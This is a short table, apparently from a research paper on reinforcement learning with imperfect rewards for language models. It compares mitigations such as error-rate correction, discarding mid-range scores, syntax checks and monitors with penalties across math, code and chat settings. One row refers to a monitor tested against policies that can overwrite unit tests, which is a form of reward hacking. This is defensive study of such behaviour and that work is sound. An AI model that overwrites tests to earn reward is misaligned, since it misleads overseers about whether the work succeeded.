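| Correcting for error rates | Gains in mathematics | Gains in mathematics, small ones on APPS | Untested |
| Discarding mid-range scores | Untested | Small gains on code | Untested |
| Retraining on failures | No pattern to learn | Gains on chat data; untested for code policies | Prevented collapse in mathematics; untested on code |
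| Monitor with a penalty or screening | Untested | Untested | Worked on code with overwritable tests; untested with a learned reward model |
| Combining scores with tests | Untested | Gains on repository tasks | Untested |
| Checking syntax first | Untested | Gains on contest problems | Untested |
| Correct rewards on some steps | Untested | Untested | Prevented collapse in arithmetic when frequent; untested on code |
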